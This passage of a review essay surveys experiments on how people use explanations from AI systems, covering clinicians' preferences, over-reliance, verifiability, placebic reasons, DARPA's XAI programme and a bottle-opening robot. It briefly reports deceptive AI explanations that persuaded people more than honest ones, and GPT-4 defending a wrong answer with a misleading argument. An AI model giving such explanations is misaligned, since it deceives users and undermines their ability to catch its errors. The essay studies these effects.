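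Users' preferences also depend on what they want to do next. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) asked users to rank explanations of what an automated building was doing in six scenes. A causal explanation might be that the meeting room door is locked because it is before 8:30 a.m. Users ranked causal explanations first slightly more often than counterfactual ones, but they also ranked causal explanations third more often. Those who felt they needed an explanation and wanted to change the situation strongly preferred counterfactuals. By that reasoning, an applicant who was refused a loan would want a counterfactual more than an applicant whose loan was approved.

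### Lists, rules, pictures and prose

The most detailed comparison of explanation types comes from hospitals. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 nurses and physicians five synthetic patients whom a neural network had flagged as likely to die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For each patient, participants saw three explanations in random order:

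- a feature attribution from integrated gradients, which scored individual readings such as the oxygen supplied at a given hour
- a counterfactual, which showed the readings that would have brought the patient below the alert threshold
- a rule, which listed conditions that were enough to keep the patient above it

Participants then rated whether each explanation had increased their trust in the model and their understanding of it, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Attributions scored highest on both. For trust, they averaged 0.54, compared with 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. All three averages lie between neutral and mild agreement, so the clinicians didn't like any of the types very much. The differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically clear when participants rated the types in general at the end.

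Brown and colleagues recommend that clinical systems show attributions first, but the design of their study weakens this advice. The attribution display contained the five highest-scoring features plus any others that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule, so clinicians may have rated it higher because it contained more information. An expert had also confirmed that the patients in all the alerts looked high-risk, so we cannot tell from the ratings which type of explanation would help a nurse recognise a false alarm.

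Clinicians wanted short explanations, as Miller's account predicts. Thirty of the 39 preferred the top few features to a full list, and 32 of the 38 who answered preferred a short rule. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) likewise describes an experiment in which more complex explanations left users less satisfied. However, the low-rated counterfactuals in the 30 scenarios included some that people found too simple and others that they found too complex.

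Yet 18 of the 39 clinicians wanted to see more than one type together, and combinations also did well in other studies. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 14 health professionals in Bangladesh assessed explanations of risk in pregnancy and chose a hybrid in 30 of 42 responses. Each person gave three responses, so this is weaker evidence than it appears. For *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), Wagner and Schlippe surveyed 33 physicians, who gave the best ratings to a box drawn around the suspicious area together with a written report. This combination beat the other visual and written explanations on understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. Perhaps people want few causes but like to see them in more than one form. Half of the physicians also trusted false diagnoses across the methods tested.

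Which explanations users prefer can depend on the question they are asked. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten participants rated explanations for a system that assesses how far a cancer has spread. For likelihood of adopting the system, the median rating was 5.0 out of 5 with feature attributions and 4.5 with concept-based explanations. For usefulness, the medians were 3.5 for attributions and 4.0 for concepts. With only ten participants, either difference could be due to chance.

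Many comparisons also vary both the content and the format of explanations, which makes it hard to tell why users prefer one. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, asked 32 clinicians to compare LIME's weights, highlighted passages from patients' notes, similar past patients, and prose written by a language model. A clinician who liked the prose might have liked its reasons or found sentences easier to read.

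*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) separated the effects of content and format in explanations of QCancer, a calculator that estimates a person's risk of cancer. Members of the public and medical students saw either SHAP values as a chart or the effects of removing one feature at a time (single removal) as a chart or text. Overall, people reported better comprehension and more trust with single removal, but only the text version did better than the SHAP chart, so the advantage apparently came from a preference for text.

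A developer who relied on the overall ratings might have adopted single removal for the wrong reason. Its explanation for the loan applicant who scores 90, written as a sentence, would be that only the payment record mattered. That clear sentence would probably please more people than a chart of Shapley values, but it would mislead them about the decision.

Confidence and accuracy figures can help a user judge how far to rely on an output, but they don't give a reason for it. Miller's review suggests that people will not find such figures satisfying as explanations unless a cause comes with them. They can still be useful. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment with 272 people in which the system's record on similar past cases improved decisions, while its overall accuracy did not. Participants who decided better did not report understanding the system better, so a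 satisfaction questionnaire could have missed the benefit.

### Physicians, nurses, patients and developers

Physicians and patients may prefer different explanations of the same diagnosis. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence*, published by the news site Bioengineer.org in November 2026, reported on a study that used clinical scenarios. Physicians and patient proxies (people who answered in the role of patients) both valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms, but the proxies were significantly more satisfied than the physicians with counterfactual explanations.

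This fits the finding about automated buildings if patients care more about what could turn out differently. It also fits the lower ratings hospital staff gave counterfactuals in Brown and colleagues' study. But someone imagining an illness may not react as a sick person would.

Clinicians' views of explanations also differ by profession. Physicians in Brown and colleagues' study considered explanations more important after working through the five cases than before, while nurses' views did not change. Brown and colleagues suspect that physicians use explanations to reason about diagnosis and treatment, while nurses more often follow set protocols that an explanation is unlikely to change. They cite earlier research in which physicians wanted insight into a patient's condition and nurses wanted information they could act on directly.

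The people who build AI systems have different priorities from the people who use them. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing routines, while the experts put more emphasis on technical characteristics and performance figures. Sixteen interviews are too few to establish how common these views are, but they show why developers' own preferences are a poor guide to what users want.

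### Six ways to lay out a model's reasoning

Language models have added a new form of explanation, written reasoning, which users can read without training. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested whether the layout people prefer for this reasoning is also the one that helps them check the answer. They do not assume the text faithfully records what the model computed.

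The researchers had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, factual questions and logic in six formats, and kept 27 that it answered correctly in all six. For part of the study, they planted one error in some of the texts. They recruited 50 participants through announcements in university classes. Each participant worked on three problems and, for one of them, looked for errors in all six formats. At the end, participants chose the format they liked best.

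| Format | What the reader sees | Preferred by | False alarms on correct reasoning | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard I/O | A direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | Steps in a plain sequence | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Self-consistency | One chain chosen by majority vote, with the level of agreement | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan-and-Solve | A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
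| Least-to-Most | A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Buffer of Thoughts | A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Plan-and-Solve was the most popular format, but its readers missed or misplaced over 40% of the planted errors and often saw errors in correct reasoning. Readers made both kinds of mistake least often with the plain sequence of steps. Lim and colleagues conclude that a format can seem more useful without making reasoning easier to check.

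Some of these differences amount to only a few responses. Plan-and-Solve won by 13 votes to 11. Each participant checked only one text per format for errors, and some of those texts did contain an error, so the false-alarm rates are consistent with about two false alarms for the plain sequence and five for Least-to-Most. The gap in locating errors, 95.5% against 57.1%, is much harder to attribute to chance. But the formats also differed in length and wording, and the position of the error may have made it easier to spot in some texts than in others.

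Participants' other answers suggest that many knew which format was easier to check. Sixteen said the plain sequence made errors easiest to detect, while six chose Plan-and-Solve. But 16 said Plan-and-Solve gave them the most confidence in a decision, and only four chose the plain sequence. Their overall preference may therefore have reflected confidence more than the ability to find mistakes.

### Explanations with no content

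A bank could tell every refused applicant, "We could not approve your loan because it did not meet our criteria for approval." The sentence is true and has the form of a reason, but the applicant can't learn from it which criteria the application failed to meet. Psychologists call this a placebic explanation, after the placebo pill.

Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz tested empty reasons in the 1970s by asking people at a photocopier to let them go first. One reason they gave was that they had to make copies, which is true of anyone using a photocopier. This worked about as well as a real reason when the request was small, but not when it was larger. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises the theory that people notice when no reason is given, but think carefully about a reason's content only if something prompts them to. If so, an applicant might accept the bank's empty sentence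 about a small overdraft but object to it about a mortgage.

In a small 2019 study, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the idea on an AI program that recommended food, and found that empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. A false explanation can do more damage than an empty one. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) reports that such systems convinced people more than honest ones did and could strengthen belief in misinformation.

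People do not always accept whatever a system offers. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared faithful explanations, random ones and none for three classifiers with accuracies of about 97%, 76% and 3%. Neither kind of explanation increased people's reported trust in any classifier, and explanations reduced reported trust in the best one. Neither kind persuaded people to trust the worst classifier. For the middle one, people's behaviour showed the most trust with faithful explanations and the most mistrust with random ones.

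Participants in that experiment labelled the same items as the classifier and could see when it was wrong. Someone reading a letter about their loan application cannot check the decision this way, because they do not know what the right decision would have been.

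## Whether explanations improve people's decisions

Researchers have measured the usefulness of explanations by testing whether they help people predict a system's outputs (simulatability), notice its mistakes, make better decisions with its help, or find faults in a model before anyone uses it. An explanation that helps with one of these tasks may not help with the others. For example, a loan officer who knows a bank's scoring formula can predict every score but may not know which applicants the formula misjudges.

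In a typical experiment, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. To isolate the effect of explanations, researchers need a comparison group that gets the same recommendations without explanations. If the comparison group gets no help, people who get explanations may do better only because they also get recommendations.

### Accepting right and wrong advice

Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Suppose a loan officer approves or denies 100 applications with advice from a system that is correct on 80 of them. Since there are only two options, rejecting wrong advice produces the right decision.

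| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 68 | 10 | 68 + 10 = 78 |
| Explanations that make all advice more convincing | 74 | 15 | 74 + 5 = 79 |
| Explanations that help the officer tell right advice from wrong | 74 | 5 | 74 + 15 = 89 |
| Officer accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 80 + 0 = 80 |

The convincing explanations cut under-reliance from 12 cases to 6 but raise over-reliance from 10 to 15. Overall accuracy improves slightly, although the officer catches only 5 of the system's 20 mistakes instead of 10. The bank would get better results by following the system every time. With the explanations in the third row, the officer and the system together outperform the system alone. If they also outperform the officer alone, researchers call this complementary performance.

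For yes-or-no decisions, the effect of adding explanations is

change in accuracy = p × (rise in acceptance of right advice) − (1 − p) × (rise in acceptance of wrong advice)

where p is the share of cases the system gets right. If explanations raise both acceptance rates by 10 percentage points, accuracy rises by 6 points when p is 0.8 and stays the same when p is 0.5. An explanation can therefore improve average accuracy without giving any clue to which advice is right, as long as the system is right more than half the time.

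Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging reliance by outcomes. Suppose two loan applications are identical and the system gives the same advice on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Accepting the advice would count as appropriate in one case and as over-reliance in the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the person relied on whichever was more likely to be right, their own judgment or the system's, given what was known at the time. The outcome is a poor way to judge a single decision, but outcomes counted over many cases still show whether explanations help people catch errors.

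### When explanations mainly increase agreement

Explanations often looked helpful in early experiments because the AI system was far more accurate than the people it advised. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI system's advice and explanations, but the system alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that persuaded people to accept more of its advice would have raised their scores.

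Bansal and colleagues therefore used tasks on which people and the system were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The researchers recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 remained in each group after screening. Some worked alone, some saw the system's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and, for the LSAT questions, short arguments that a researcher had adapted from a test-preparation book.

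On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the system 84%. People who saw the system's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of that answer reached 88%. On the other tasks, working with the system also helped, but adding explanations to the confidence figure did not significantly improve accuracy. For beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the system's preferred answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the explanations helped people even when the system was wrong, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes.

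More recent trials have found similar effects. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI system was right, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it when the system was wrong. The gain alone adds 4.6 points to average accuracy, so a hospital that looked only at the average could miss the harm to patients the system misdiagnosed.

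iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports on a trial in which evaluators screened real entries to a social-impact competition run through MIT Solve. Recommendations from a language model improved the evaluators' decisions when they came without reasons. With written explanations, evaluators followed more of the advice and challenged fewer of its mistakes, and their decisions did not improve.

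### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people do better when they can see the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its formula or did not. All participants saw the same predicted price for nearly every apartment, so any difference in their behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

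For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw eight features and no formula. Participants would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied the model.

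Both versions of the formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, and neither considered the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. To see whether people would notice the flaw, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who didn't. The invented apartment had no real price to compare with, but for a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, participants who saw the formula made larger errors than those who didn't, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

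Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In their last experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. For these participants, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared, which supports the suspicion. The note also helped people catch the error, which a full account of the model had not done.

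### Finding faults in a model

Data scientists use explanations to check a model before an organisation deploys it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, presented in 2020, Kaur, Nori and colleagues planted common faults in a dataset of people's incomes from the 1994 US census and watched 11 data scientists look for them. Five used SHAP charts, and six used charts of a generalised additive model, an inherently interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

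One planted fault replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, which made the predicted chance of a high income jump at exactly 38. Four of the 11 participants noticed something odd. Another said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one noticed that the data contained three names for the same type of employer. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

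The researchers then surveyed 197 practitioners and showed some of them charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared the most important. These practitioners were less confident that the model was reasonable than those who saw the correct charts, but they rated it just as ready for deployment. Few people in either group mentioned suspicions about the data, the model or the tool. Practitioners read the additive model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts.

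Neither part of that work included people without explanation tools, so it could not show whether the tools helped or harmed. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, an experiment with 119 practitioners. Those with the tools spent about a fifth as much time on the task as those without, and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, the tendency to settle for an answer that seems good enough when time and attention are limited.

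### Making people think first

If people accept explanations without examining them, a designer could make that harder. Sun divides remedies for over-reliance into those that get users to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand the system and how reliable it is. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) combined the two by adding cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick judgements, to a system that explained its advice.

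Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The others had to decide first and could then change their answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. When the system was wrong, participants chose ingredients as follows:

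| | Right ingredient | The system's wrong ingredient | Another wrong ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation shown immediately | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| Made to think first | 27% | 48% | 26% |

People who worked without the system picked the right ingredient in 49% of these cases. Thinking first therefore reversed less than half of the drop in accuracy caused by the wrong advice. Across all the questions, the two groups with AI help scored 56% and 57%, compared with 42% for people alone. Later researchers pointed out that the interruptions also made people rely less on the system when it was right.

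Every participant who got advice also got an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations increased over-reliance, but it does show that the way a system presents the same explanation matters. However, people tended to give lower ratings to the designs that best protected them from errors. On the whole task, including the substitute, thinking first clearly helped only participants who enjoy mental effort. Their success rate when the system was wrong rose from 2% to 11%.

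### Making the answer easier to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of a right answer. Many earlier explanations did not reduce that effort. For example, reading an argument about a passage takes about as long as answering the question oneself. If this account is right, explanations should reduce over-reliance when a task is hard but its explanation is easy to check.

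Researchers used mazes to test whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI, in five studies of 731 people in total. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI system suggested the right one 80% of the time. Some participants also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. The highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance on small and medium mazes. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and appeared to raise accuracy.

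In the other studies, over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to follow, such as a highlighted path instead of a list of directions ("left, up, right, up"), and when the researchers paid more for correct answers. These results are good evidence for the theory because the researchers deliberately varied the effort of checking instead of inferring it afterwards. But whenever the answer was wrong, the explanation crossed a wall of the maze, and few real decisions come with explanations that reveal errors so clearly.

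Fok and Weld argue more generally that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. In one of their examples, someone asks where Einstein was born, and the system highlights a sentence from a trusted source saying that he was born in Ulm. The reader can accept that answer at once. In the other, the system calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The reader still has to read the rest of the review to check that answer, which is wrong because the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible.

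Fok and Weld reviewed 29 comparisons from published studies. They judged that the explanation let people verify the system's answer in five of them, and all five achieved complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, people did equally well when shown only the system's answer and confidence. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public, so they could easily have called an explanation verifiable because it had worked, without meaning to.

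An experiment by Chen and colleagues, described in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), suggests that an explanation can also help if it lets people partly check the AI's answer. The experiment compared highlighted features with examples of similar cases on two tasks, one using tables of data and the other text. Only the examples improved people's overall performance. A similar case with a known outcome gives the user evidence, though not proof, about the case being decided, whereas highlighted features mainly describe the model.

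People also have to take the opportunity to check. *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that explanations with links to sources can reduce over-reliance, although few people inspect the sources. Some explanations also make checking harder. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), GPT-4 defends a wrong answer about whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence describes two young boys throwing pebbles into water, and the second says that two boys are throwing pebbles into water, so the second follows. GPT-4 argues that it does not, because it leaves out the boys' clothes and the dirt path. This argument tests whether the second sentence is complete instead of whether it is true, and a reader who doesn't notice the switch will check the wrong thing.

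Under the hypothesis, explanations can do little to improve loan and bail decisions, because nobody can verify on the day of the decision that an applicant will repay or that a defendant will not reoffend. Fok and Weld accept that such uncertainty limits how much any explanation can help. A loan officer could still use an explanation to check facts, such as by looking in the file for missed payments that it cites.

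### Visual puzzles and logic questions

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested people on visual puzzles in which they chose the missing panel of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI system's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the AI's answer, and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but it rose after the explanation. Small studies like this one can easily seem to prove more than they do.

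Two more studies, one using visual puzzles and the other LSAT questions, assigned 20 students to each type of support. In both, the system answered six of the ten items correctly. Below, "recovery" means rejecting the system's wrong answer and choosing the right one.

| Task and support | Right advice accepted | Recovery from wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
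| Puzzles, probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, people given fluent explanations caught 16.2% of the system's errors (13 of 80), while those given probabilities caught 37.5% (30 of 80). Each condition had 20 people, who each saw four wrong answers. The first version of the paper presented this as evidence that fluent explanations suppress people's ability to recover from errors. It reported a highly significant difference in recovery, but the test statistic was the same as the one for accuracy, and the comparison included a computed policy as well as groups of people.

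In the revised version, the difference in recovery across the four types of AI support is not significant (p = .055). If the type of support made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 5.5% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. The study therefore leaves open whether explanations hide errors. The revision also has a new title, and SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) points out that the word "persuasion" no longer appears in the text. Cohen and colleagues now conclude that no single type of support is consistently best and that the choice should depend on the task.

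The LSAT results are a good reason for that change. People with the language model's explanations were right 72.5% of the time, well above the system's 60%. No group worked alone, so this does not prove complementary performance. The test statistic reported for recovery on the LSAT is again the same as the one for accuracy, so the advantage in accuracy is the safer finding.

The verifiability hypothesis could explain the contrast. Readers can check an argument about an LSAT passage against the passage, but they have to translate an argument about a visual pattern back into shapes. However, Fok and Weld had classified LSAT explanations as unverifiable, based on the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which such explanations gave no benefit beyond that of a confidence figure. The newer explanations may have been easier to check, or they may have helped in some other way. Neither experiment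 measured whether people checked the explanations.

The probabilities were also a better guide to the system's errors on the puzzles than on the LSAT. The puzzle system often spread its probabilities over several options, so people could see that it was unsure, whereas the language model frequently gave very high probabilities to wrong LSAT answers. A confidence figure is therefore a good substitute for an explanation only if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

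Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the puzzle answers would have been if they had used the system's answer when it clearly favoured one option and the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, higher than for any group of participants. They derived this rule from answers they had already collected, so it still needs to be tested with new people. The result suggests that deciding whether the person or the system should answer may help more than explaining the system's answer.

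### Helpful without being faithful, and faithful without helping

In the maze experiments, explanations helped people without being faithful. Participants saw paths that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had produced both the paths and the answers, so the paths did not represent any system's computation. The paths still reduced over-reliance on the hardest mazes, because participants could check them against the walls.

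Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words when it is right and punctuation when it is wrong. The highlighting helps users only as long as that pattern holds, and they cannot tell if it stops. Fok and Weld conclude that, for a single decision, it matters less whether an explanation is faithful than whether users can verify the answer with it. This is convincing for mazes, where a path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves the answer, regardless of who drew it or why. But it offers little to a refused applicant. An applicant told to find a guarantor usually cannot test the advice without applying again, so its value depends on whether it is true of the model.

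The apartment formula, by contrast, was completely faithful because it was the model itself. It even displayed the $350,000 per bathroom that caused the error, yet people who saw it made worse estimates for the unusual apartments. The highlighted film review shows another way a faithful explanation can mislead. The praise may really be what led the system to call the review positive, and seeing it highlighted gives a reader more reason to accept the wrong answer.

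Fok and Weld suggest that faithful explanations may become more valuable over time, as people build a mental model of a system (their beliefs about how it works and when it will fail). Participants in the apartment experiments saw only a couple of dozen apartments, which may be too few to test this. In that time, people who saw the two-feature formula learned to predict the model's output, but not when it would be wrong.

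## What DARPA's explainable AI programme tested and found

From 2017 to 2021, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a research programme on explaining AI systems to the people who use them. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) describes the goal as helping end users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" such systems. End users here are people who depend on a system they did not build, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide which of an AI system's recommendations to pursue, or an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission.

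The programme covered more than post-hoc explanations. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a report by Gunning and Aha from the middle of the programme, describes three strategies: changing neural networks so that they learn more explainable features, building interpretable models, and fitting a simple model to approximate a black box, as LIME does. Of the eleven teams that developed systems, five worked only on data analysis (such as finding events of interest in video and text), three only on autonomy (such as controlling vehicles or playing games), and three on both.

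A twelfth team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA first asked it for a computational model of how explanations affect people. That proved too ambitious, so the team produced a descriptive model instead. In it, an explanation changes the user's mental model of the system, and that mental model affects how well the user performs with the system and how much they trust it. Researchers can measure each step.

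### From common test problems to separate studies

The US Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the teams' work. Its plan for the first phase had four conditions: the explainable system with all its explanations, the same system with some of them, the same system with none, and a leading system not built to give explanations. This was a good design because it isolates the effect of the explanations and shows whether making the system explainable reduced its performance.

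In the first 18 months, each team chose its own test problem. DARPA had planned for the teams to spend the remaining 30 months on one of two common problems that the government would set. According to Gunning and colleagues, the managers soon decided it would be more valuable to try many approaches on many problems, so the teams kept running separate user studies. In the final year, the Naval Research Laboratory used an Explanation Scoring System to rate the design of each study, including the task, the choice of users, the hypothesis, the data collection and the analysis.

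The change made the results hard to compare. A high design score means that a study was well designed to answer its question, not that its explanations worked better than another team's. If one team's explanations improve people's results in a video game by ten points and another's improve the reading of medical images by five, the difference could come from the tasks, the users or the AI systems. The programme could show that an explanation helped in its own setting, but not which of the eleven teams had the best method. Giving every team the same problem would have allowed a ranking, although the winner might not have done as well on other tasks.

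Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, puts the total number of participants at about 12,700. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiment, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked through it alone, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Turek, who managed the programme in its later years, lists these lessons from the studies:

- Users prefer systems that explain their decisions to systems that only give decisions.
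- Explanations improve performance only if the task is difficult enough for people to need them.
- They help more when the AI system is wrong, and especially in unusual cases.
- The effort of interpreting them can make people perform worse.
- The results of a measure can change over time.
- Users trust a system more if it also takes advice.

Turek gives no figures for the claim about wrong answers, and it conflicts with other experiments. In Bansal and colleagues' tests with beer reviews and law-school questions, for example, and in the 2025 trial with medical students, explanations made people less accurate when the system was wrong. The tasks may explain the difference. People in those experiments had to accept or reject advice on one case after another, while some of DARPA's teams asked users to study a system and work out when it would fail.

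The programme also began with the assumption that the most accurate models are the hardest to explain, and some of its results went against this. Turek describes a Berkeley technique that checks whether the part of an image behind a classifier's decision resembles the evidence it relied on in training, and corrects the decision if it does not. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird photographs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These results show that tools built for explanation can improve a model, but they don't show that people understood the model better.

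### A robot that opens medicine bottles

The team led by the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested explanations of a physical robot. In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) taught it to open medicine bottles with safety caps. A robot cannot learn this from video alone, because video does not show how hard a hand presses on the cap. So people wearing a glove with force sensors demonstrated the task 64 times on three bottles. One had no lock, one needed a push and a twist, and one needed a pinch and a twist.

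The robot learned two models from these demonstrations. One, the symbolic planner, treats each demonstration as a sentence whose words are actions such as "grasp", "push", "twist" and "pull". It learns a grammar that gives the probability of each possible next action based on the actions so far, and uses this to choose what to do next.

The touch-based model chooses the next action from the forces on the robot's gripper. The gripper produces 3 force readings and the glove produces 26, so the model first converts the robot's readings into an estimate of what a human hand would have felt. It then predicts what the person would have done next. A third program combines the two models and picks the action most probable given both the grammar and the forces.

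The robot made 31 attempts at each of five bottles, two of which were new to it. The combined system had the highest success rate on every bottle, and overall it did significantly better than either model alone. The planner and the touch-based model did not differ significantly overall, but the planner was slightly better on the bottle without a lock, and the touch-based model was better on the one that needed a pinch. On the two new bottles, the planner did about as well as on the other three, while the touch-based model did much worse.

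The researchers then divided 150 people into five groups. Everyone watched the robot succeed once and fail once. Four of the groups also saw an explanation: the planner's steps in real time, the forces on the gripper in real time, both, or a written summary at the end. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a bottle. Finally, they watched a new attempt without an explanation and predicted the robot's next action from eight options. The table compares each of the four groups with the group that saw no explanation.

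| Explanation | Trust rating | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's steps | Higher (p = .027) | Higher (p = .004) |
| Forces on the gripper | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Both | Higher (p = .019) | Higher (p = .002) |
| Written summary | No significant difference | Higher (p = .036) |

The parts of the system that most increased trust differed from those that most improved performance. Displaying the forces did not significantly increase trust, even though the robot needed its sense of touch to perform well, especially on the bottle with the most complex lock. If a designer kept only the components that increased trust, the touch-based model would be dropped and the robot would open fewer bottles. Edmonds and colleagues recommend choosing some components for performance and others for trust.

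Following that recommendation risks giving unfaithful explanations, because both models influence each action in the combined system and the planner's steps show only part of the cause. If the grammar slightly favoured a twist but the forces led the robot to push again, someone who saw only the plan would not learn why it pushed.

The evidence on trust is also weaker than the evidence on prediction. Five groups make ten pairs, and the more pairs researchers compare, the more likely one is to differ by chance. A common correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.5%. At that threshold, the improvements in prediction from the planner's steps and the combined display would still be significant, but none of the differences in trust would be.

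Edmonds and colleagues treat accurate prediction as a second measure of trust. But someone who accurately predicts that a robot will fail has good reason not to trust it. All the groups watched the same robot, so the higher trust ratings were an improvement only if the other groups had underrated it. The researchers compared the groups' ratings with each other, not with the robot's success rate.

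### A game agent that had memorised its moves

A team led by the company Charles River Analytics wanted to explain the behaviour of agents, programs that choose one action after another. Its first agent played Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers the paths of a board while avoiding enemies. The agent had learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and favouring those that led to higher scores. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) report in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that it consistently finished all or most of the first level and sometimes turned into a side path just before meeting an enemy.

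The team planned to explain such moves with counterfactuals. If the agent turned west, a program would remove the enemy and check what the agent did instead. If the agent then went straight on, the explanation would be that it had turned to avoid the enemy. But the agent did not respond consistently to the altered situations, and the team spent a long time looking for a fault in its explanation program before suspecting the agent.

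The researchers then gave the agent boards with fewer enemies or none, boards with some paths already covered, and different starting positions. Its score fell sharply each time, even when the change made the game no harder. The agent had memorised good actions for the situations it usually met but had not learned a general rule for choosing them. Druce and colleagues compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so and would not know what to do in an unscripted scene.

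The team calls the agent's actions "fundamentally unexplainable", which slightly overstates the finding. "It memorised this move for this position" is a true explanation, and it is useful because it gives an operator reason not to rely on the agent in situations it has not practised. But there was no explanation in terms of enemies and goals, which is what a spectator would expect. A program that wrote a sensible reason for every move would have hidden the memorisation. The team discovered it because their explanations had to match what the agent did when the game changed.

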